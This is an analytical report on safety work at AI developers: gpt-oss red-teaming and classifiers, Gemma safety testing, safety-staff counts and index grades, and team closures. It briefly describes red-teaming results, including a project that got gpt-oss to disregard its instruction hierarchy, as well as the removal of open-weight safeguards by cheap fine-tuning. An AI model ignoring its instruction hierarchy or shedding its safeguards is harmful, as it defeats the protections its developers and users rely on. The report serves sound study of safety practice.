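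OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025 and invited volunteers to look for vulnerabilities the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* describes a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, with a $500,000 prize fund. According to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition*, teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and judges from OpenAI and other laboratories would award $50,000 to each of ten winners.

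OpenAI's staff had tested the models against known jailbreaks, but the contest rewarded vulnerabilities nobody had identified before, as Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. The contest also targeted the smaller model, which the staff had not retrained to be harmful.

MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre, reports that more than 600 teams and 5,900 people took part. Teams were limited to five people, so 600 teams could include only about 3,000 of them, and many of the others probably signed up without submitting anything. One of the ten winners, Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, used its entry to argue for testing whole AI agents as well as the models inside them. The centre's own team studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a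 model's reasoning.

The contest ended with a workshop where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by the participant ndurner, singles out a project that got the model to disregard the ranking of instructions it was supposed to follow. OpenAI's tests had already shown that gpt-oss was weaker than o4-mini in this area, and roughly by how much. The outsiders found a new way to exploit that weakness.

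The contest was cheap for what it produced. More than 98% of the teams won no money, and the whole prize fund was at most half of what OpenAI assumed a single serious attacker might spend on computing. OpenAI ran the contest after its own tests and needed staff to judge the entries, though a company looking to save on red-teamers could find the low cost tempting. The findings came too late to protect people who had already downloaded the model, but they could help with the next one. Meanwhile, Petropoulos and colleagues report that others have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

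### The safety classifier

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight moderation classifiers fine-tuned from gpt-oss. TechInformed reports that they build on Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI developed for its own use. A developer using them writes a safety policy, and the classifiers check whether a text breaks it. Unlike Mistral's Shieldstral, they also show their reasoning.

In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the classifiers beat gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies to the same text at once. OpenAI acknowledged that conventional classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that running a reasoning model on every message may be too slow or costly. It did not repeat the worst-case tests because it trained the classifiers without adding biological or cybersecurity data.

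OpenAI worked for months with ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, to learn what developers needed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, it then released the classifiers as a preview so that researchers and safety specialists could suggest improvements. It left developers to decide how to use the results, "if at all". ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* welcomes the classifiers as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. The same permanence is a drawback in a model that turns out to be dangerous.

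### What Google tested in Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five open-weight models with between 2.3 billion and 31 billion parameters. The company developed them with its internal safety and responsible AI teams and says they went through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models. Staff and automated systems checked for hate speech, harassment, sexual material (including material about children) and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. They tested the models without safety filters, which is the right way to test models that many people will run without them. In the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the company adds that it filtered child sexual abuse material out of the training data at several stages.

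Google reports "minimal policy violations" in its safety tests and major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, but gives no figures. Its capability results, by contrast, fill several tables. In competitive programming, for example, the rating rose from 110 for the largest Gemma 3 model to 2,150 for the largest Gemma 4 model. On weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind says only, in a sentence about balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing", that it kept the commitments in its safety framework.

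On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4's largest model scored 84.3%, against 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's test. The companies ran their tests separately, so the gap means little. But Gemma 4 seems to be at least as good at science as a model that OpenAI thought worth retraining for harm as a test, and Google describes no such test. Google could answer that several larger open-weight models already ranked above Gemma 4 for general ability. OpenAI made this kind of argument about what attackers can already download, but Google didn't make it in its report.

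The claim that Gemma gets the same evaluations as Gemini suggests that Google doesn't test its open models less, but the Gemma documents don't give the scores needed to check this. The same evaluations may also not be enough, because Gemma should be tested for malicious fine-tuning, which Gemini's evaluations need not cover. Google also promises to monitor how people use Gemma, but doesn't explain how it would track copies that run on other people's computers.

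### What ShieldGemma leaves to users

Google's counterpart to Llama Guard is ShieldGemma. The original version, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), checks text for six types of harm, including harassment, violence and dangerous content, using separate instructions for users' messages and the chatbot's replies. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) added a four-billion-parameter model that checks images and was trained partly on images generated to be hard to classify.

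As with Llama Guard, users have to install and run either version themselves, and for ShieldGemma 2 they also have to word the safety policy well. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that the classifier is "highly sensitive" to how users describe the rules, and that few benchmarks exist for this kind of tool. A small developer could install the classifier, word a rule badly and wrongly believe the application was safe. Neither version checks audio, which three of the five Gemma 4 models accept.

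### Does open release lead to more safety work?

At least for gpt-oss, outside oversight complemented OpenAI's internal safety work. Staff did the work needed before release, outside reviewers improved that work, and volunteers then looked for faults the staff had not found. Google's Gemma is a weaker example because Google tested it internally but its documents describe no outside testers.

These cases show that a company can publish weights and still test its models thoroughly, which counts against the idea that openness by itself makes developers do less safety work, though it doesn't show that openness makes them do more. OpenAI already had most of what it needed. It took its filters for hazardous data from GPT-4o and its training methods from its closed reasoning models, and an existing committee reviewed the results. Google likewise reused its Gemini evaluations. A company without a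 profitable closed business, such as Mistral in 2023, would have had to develop and pay for all of this itself.

The worst-case study is the best evidence that openness had some effect, since OpenAI did it because it planned to release weights. But the five people who wrote it may have set aside work on closed models to do so, in which case OpenAI shifted safety effort without adding any. Safety budgets from before and after the decision to release gpt-oss would help to show which happened. OpenAI has also closed safety teams, so its care over a single release can't replace those figures.

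## Safety staff and team closures at open and closed developers compared

If openness led developers to employ fewer safety staff, open developers should have a smaller share of their employees in safety than closed developers, or should have cut that share faster. Testing this would require headcounts from both groups on at least two dates, which developers don't publish. The closest substitutes are an outside estimate for four companies and some survey answers, most of which don't give the number of safety staff. Team closures are better documented, and they happened at closed developers too.

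### An outside count of safety staff

The broadest estimate comes from Olson (2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026 titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The full text, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the share was at most 3.4%.

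The companies had declined to give Olson their numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. Many bounty participants are outsiders who might be replacing staff, so counting them could make a developer that dismissed its testers and opened a bounty scheme appear to have kept its safety workforce.

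Glass.ai probably missed people too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said the count of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks, because safety is part of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable because someone who trains models full-time to refuse harmful requests may appear on LinkedIn as a machine learning engineer. If Glass.ai found only half the safety staff, the true share would be nearly 7%.

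The count does not include Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The 3.4% can therefore serve as a rough baseline for companies that mainly sell access to closed models, but there is no matching figure for open developers. The 3.4% also describes a single date, so it can't show whether any of the four companies had cut its safety staff.

Adding Meta to the count would raise a further difficulty, because its percentage of safety staff would depend on whether it was measured against the whole company or only the AI division. Critics and defenders could each choose the figure that supported their case. Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025, most of whom did not build AI models. If 100 employees had worked on model safety (an invented figure), they would have made up 0.13% of the company but 3.3% of an AI division of 3,000.

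### What companies reported about their own teams

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. It surveys the companies before each round of grading. For the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions, it asked them how many full-time-equivalent technical staff work in teams devoted mainly to safety research.

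| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | 20 to 30 | 10 or more |
| xAI | 4 | No staffing answer | Did not return the survey |
| OpenAI | Mentioned teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Named two teams, no number |
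| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | No staffing answer | No staffing answer |

DeepSeek returned none of the three surveys. Alibaba and Mistral joined the index later and haven't returned one either.

Z.ai, an open developer formerly called Zhipu AI, is the only company to have given a number twice, but its two figures cover different groups. In December it counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together, and post-training covers much besides safety. In July it counted only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. "10 or more" is also a minimum. The apparent cut of half or more in seven months could be real or could result from counting a smaller group, and Z.ai may even have added safety staff.

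Z.ai's answers about its safety framework are a reason for caution about its other answers. In both 2025 surveys, the company reported that it had published a framework and was implementing it, but in 2026 it reported that it had not published one. The 2025 answers were probably wrong, because the institute was urging Z.ai to publish the framework in July 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta confirmed in their answers that they have dedicated safety teams. Between December and July, OpenAI added "Preparedness" to its list of teams and projects. It had announced a team of that name in 2023, so the longer list reflects a fuller answer rather than new hiring.

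### Grades for safety practices

The institute's grades seem more useful because they cover nine companies, including most of the large open developers. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade | Returned the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
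| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | No |

The top three companies, which all keep their leading models closed, averaged 2.32 in July 2026. The five companies best known for open weights (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.77.

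The gap can't be read as a difference in staffing, though, because none of the 37 indicators is a count of safety staff. For the 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from documents the companies had published, and sorted it under these indicators, which fall into six areas such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

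The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor safety work is hard to distinguish from poor disclosure. The results suggest that disclosure affects scores a good deal. The five companies that returned the 2026 survey took the top five places, with Z.ai beating Alibaba by a hundredth of a point. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, but returning this one is also one of the ten indicators under information sharing. Meta returned neither of the 2025 surveys but did return the 2026 one, and its largest improvement was in information sharing, from D- to D+.

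Some indicators also inherently favour closed models. One is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer can do for a model on its own servers but hardly at all for weights it has published. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". If the graders count open release as a failing in itself, low grades for open developers are poor evidence that openness led them to neglect safety in other ways.

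The institute's campaigning also affects the grades. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This does not measure how many safety researchers the company employs. Chinese developers are at a further disadvantage, as the institute acknowledged in July 2025, because the index rewards voluntary self-governance and disclosure. These are much less customary in China, where the state already regulates AI.

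Changes in the scores avoid part of this problem, since an indicator that penalises openness does so in every edition. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the three closed leaders gained 0.15 points on average, while Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.21, so the open developers didn't fall further behind. This is weak evidence, because the scores are noisy. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47 in a single year, during which the panel grew from six reviewers to eight and then shrank to seven. Meta had also closed its best model by the last edition.

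Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only whether a developer publishes each of 100 items of information about its data, computing power, model and users. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. That edition used different criteria, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. IBM, which publishes its models' weights, came first in 2025 with 95. xAI and the closed image generator Midjourney shared last place with 14.

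Meta had come first in the 2023 edition with a score of 54, a month before it broke up its Responsible AI team. So a developer can score well on transparency while moving its safety staff out of a dedicated team, which is one more reason not to judge safety staffing by transparency scores.

### Team closures at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI are the best comparison for Meta's closures, because neither was relying for oversight on people who had downloaded its leading models. In early 2023 Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025.

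| Team | Closed | Known size | Explanation given | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Part of wider layoffs | Most moved in 2022; Microsoft dismissed the rest |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | No confirmed figure | Integration with other research | Both leaders left; others joined other teams |
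| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | No confirmed figure | Its leader wanted more independence | Leader left; others joined other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Routine reorganisation | Moved to other roles |

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had moved most of the team elsewhere in an October 2022 reorganisation, then dismissed the rest during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company. It also reported that an executive had told the team in October of heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had been adding people to work on responsible AI there and in its product teams.

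Microsoft's team shrank from about 30 people to 7, a loss of roughly three quarters, before the company closed it. Meta's Responsible AI team lost well over a third of its members before the company broke it up. The numbers are small, and both companies reassigned some people rather than dismissing them. Even so, Microsoft made the deeper cut, and it had no community of model users to cite.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had prioritized new products over safety and that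 his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Leike's complaint matters because a team can keep every researcher and still get much less done if it has to wait for chips. OpenAI has never shown how much of the promised 20% of compute the team received, so an important part of any decline would not appear in headcounts.

The other two OpenAI teams worked less directly on making models safe. AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it and the wider world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. It closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research with more independence. Mission Alignment, set up in September 2024, mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI closed the team six months after releasing gpt-oss, but people who download a model can't replace a team that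 handles internal communications.

OpenAI's changes look much like Meta's. Both companies said they were moving safety specialists closer to other work, and both kept many of them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

The race to sell products is a likely shared cause. *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a May 2025 CNBC investigation carried by NBC Los Angeles, drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals. Some were former employees who described shorter deadlines and less time for research and safety checks, with examples from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop building "nanny products". In April, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed off, a decision the company later called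 wrong.

The same pressure has affected companies' safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. By then, all four kept their leading models closed.

Safety researchers have also continued to leave closed developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. In the autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at the company's safety culture. According to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a newsletter post by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. These departures show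 that staff at closed developers can face the conflicts that critics attribute to open ones, but not that either company was shrinking its safety staff, since both could hire replacements.

### xAI

xAI doesn't fit either group. It has published the weights of some older Grok models and sells access to its newest ones. It also had very few safety staff when it last gave a figure. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that three people worked on safety research and on improvements such as jailbreak prevention, and one more on product safety. It also said that it had no formal risk management requirements for using new models widely inside the company.

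Safety staffing has since become harder to assess and has probably worsened. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Another co-founder, Tony Wu, left the same week, and by then half the founders had gone. Their farewells sounded friendly, but Musk implied he had pushed them out (Tech Brew, 2026). Wayt later reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had been laid off, been fired or resigned since SpaceX bought the company in February. It is unknown how many of them worked on safety, and outsiders could easily miss the loss of a four-person team.

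The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The company had not returned that year's survey, so this assessment reflects only what was visible from outside and does not show that xAI had no safety staff.

If xAI did lose safety staff, the turmoil after the takeover is enough to explain the loss. Its low starting point is more informative. When xAI reported four safety staff, it was two years old and already had some of the most capable models in the world. It earned its money from closed models, so a young developer can have few safety staff for reasons other than openness.

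### What open developers publish, and how they treat testers

Open developers that sincerely relied on outsiders would probably make outside testing easy. They would tell testers what safety work they had already done, so that nobody repeated it, and promise not to punish anyone for testing in good faith.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied the ten organisations whose models were downloaded most from Hugging Face, among those that had released a language model in 2025. They checked the documentation of each organisation's most popular 2025 model for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights.

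| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of what the model can do after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Only gpt-oss had published tampering tests. Some developers wrote a few sentences about training data, while IBM wrote a whole section. Four models, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, had no documentation of any of the five safeguards. Casper and colleagues also examined several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes and found that only two had documentation mentioning safety in the choice of data.

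Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing, and Z.ai may be an example. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute, in answer to a survey, that it had trained its then-current model to be good at dangerous tasks in several fields, including biology and cyberattacks, to test it. Yet the documentation for GLM-4.5, the model they examined, doesn't mention such tests. Either Z.ai didn't repeat the work for GLM-4.5, or it didn't think outsiders needed to know about it, or its survey answer was as unreliable as the one about its framework.

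The sample of ten omits Meta and Mistral, and the researchers left out separate moderation classifiers such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard because users can switch them off. Practice has also changed, as both Z.ai and Mistral staged releases in 2026. But the findings don't fit well with the idea that small safety departments explain poor reporting. Google has a large safety department, yet it wrote no more about safe training data for Gemma 3 than Alibaba did for Qwen3.

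The second expectation concerns safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Casper and colleagues write that many open developers want to support research and take part in schemes that reward people for finding flaws. But some major ones don't consistently offer safe harbours, and some impose legal terms or technical obstacles that make it harder to test their safeguards.

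Testers need this protection because red-teaming often looks like misuse. Someone who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and a licence that forbids harmful uses may forbid the question too. A tester with downloaded weights faces less risk than one using a closed model, because the developer can't close an account or monitor what the tester does. The risk comes when the tester publishes the results, which is also when they become useful to others. A university's lawyers may well advise a researcher to pick a different model for this reason.

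A safe harbour also costs little to offer. A company that cut its red team because it expected volunteers to do the job would save several salaries, and a few paragraphs of legal text would make the volunteers more likely to take part. A developer that praises community testing but offers no safe harbour is therefore probably not relying very heavily on volunteers. But an executive might carelessly assume that outsiders will find the faults, and never ask what they need to do so. In that case, the company would still be replacing staff with volunteers, and the lack of a safe harbour would make the substitution worse.

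Some open developers treat outside testers well. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 that the evaluators it invited could publish their findings after release without its approval. OpenAI, by contrast, required evaluators to get its approval before publishing pre-release results. METR published such a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks, according to the institute's 2026 edition.

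### What the comparison can attribute to openness

The data give one pooled share for four mainly closed companies and none for open ones. Nobody can therefore use real figures to repeat the calculation from the invented example at the start of the report, or work out how much of any decline was due to openness.

Microsoft and OpenAI had no community of model users to rely on for oversight when they broke up teams, and the pressures that explain their decisions also affected Meta, so openness isn't needed to explain Meta's cuts. Openness could have made those cuts somewhat deeper, but comparing a few teams with different jobs couldn't detect an effect of that size.

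The low grades of open developers are even harder to interpret, because these companies also differ from the closed leaders in other ways. Mistral and DeepSeek are smaller than OpenAI or Google. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek work under Chinese regulation. A company that is behind the leaders may also publish its weights to win users it couldn't attract otherwise, and it will have less money for safety staff whether or not it publishes them.

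Comparisons within a single company avoid most of these problems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not tested GPT-5.5, a closed model, by training it to excel at dangerous tasks. It thought such a test unnecessary for a model whose weights it would not release, and said it had run one for gpt-oss. Meta likewise reported extra safety training for Muse Spark Open. In both cases, the decision to publish weights led to more internal work on that model. However, both companies had established safety teams, so their choices are a poor guide to what a start-up would do.

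Openness could also reduce safety work even if developers don't rely on a community to do it. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. Even a model that resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning might fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. A manager who knows this could reasonably decide not to pay for another month of refusal training. Staffing would then fall because the safeguards don't last, not because anyone expected outsiders to provide them. The two motives would look identical in a comparison of headcounts.

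The main question this comparison leaves open is whether some developers never hired safety staff because they expected others to do the work. Mistral is the obvious candidate. Testing this would require counts of safety staff from the first two years of closed start-ups of about Mistral's age and size. xAI is the nearest available example, and it reported only four safety staff.
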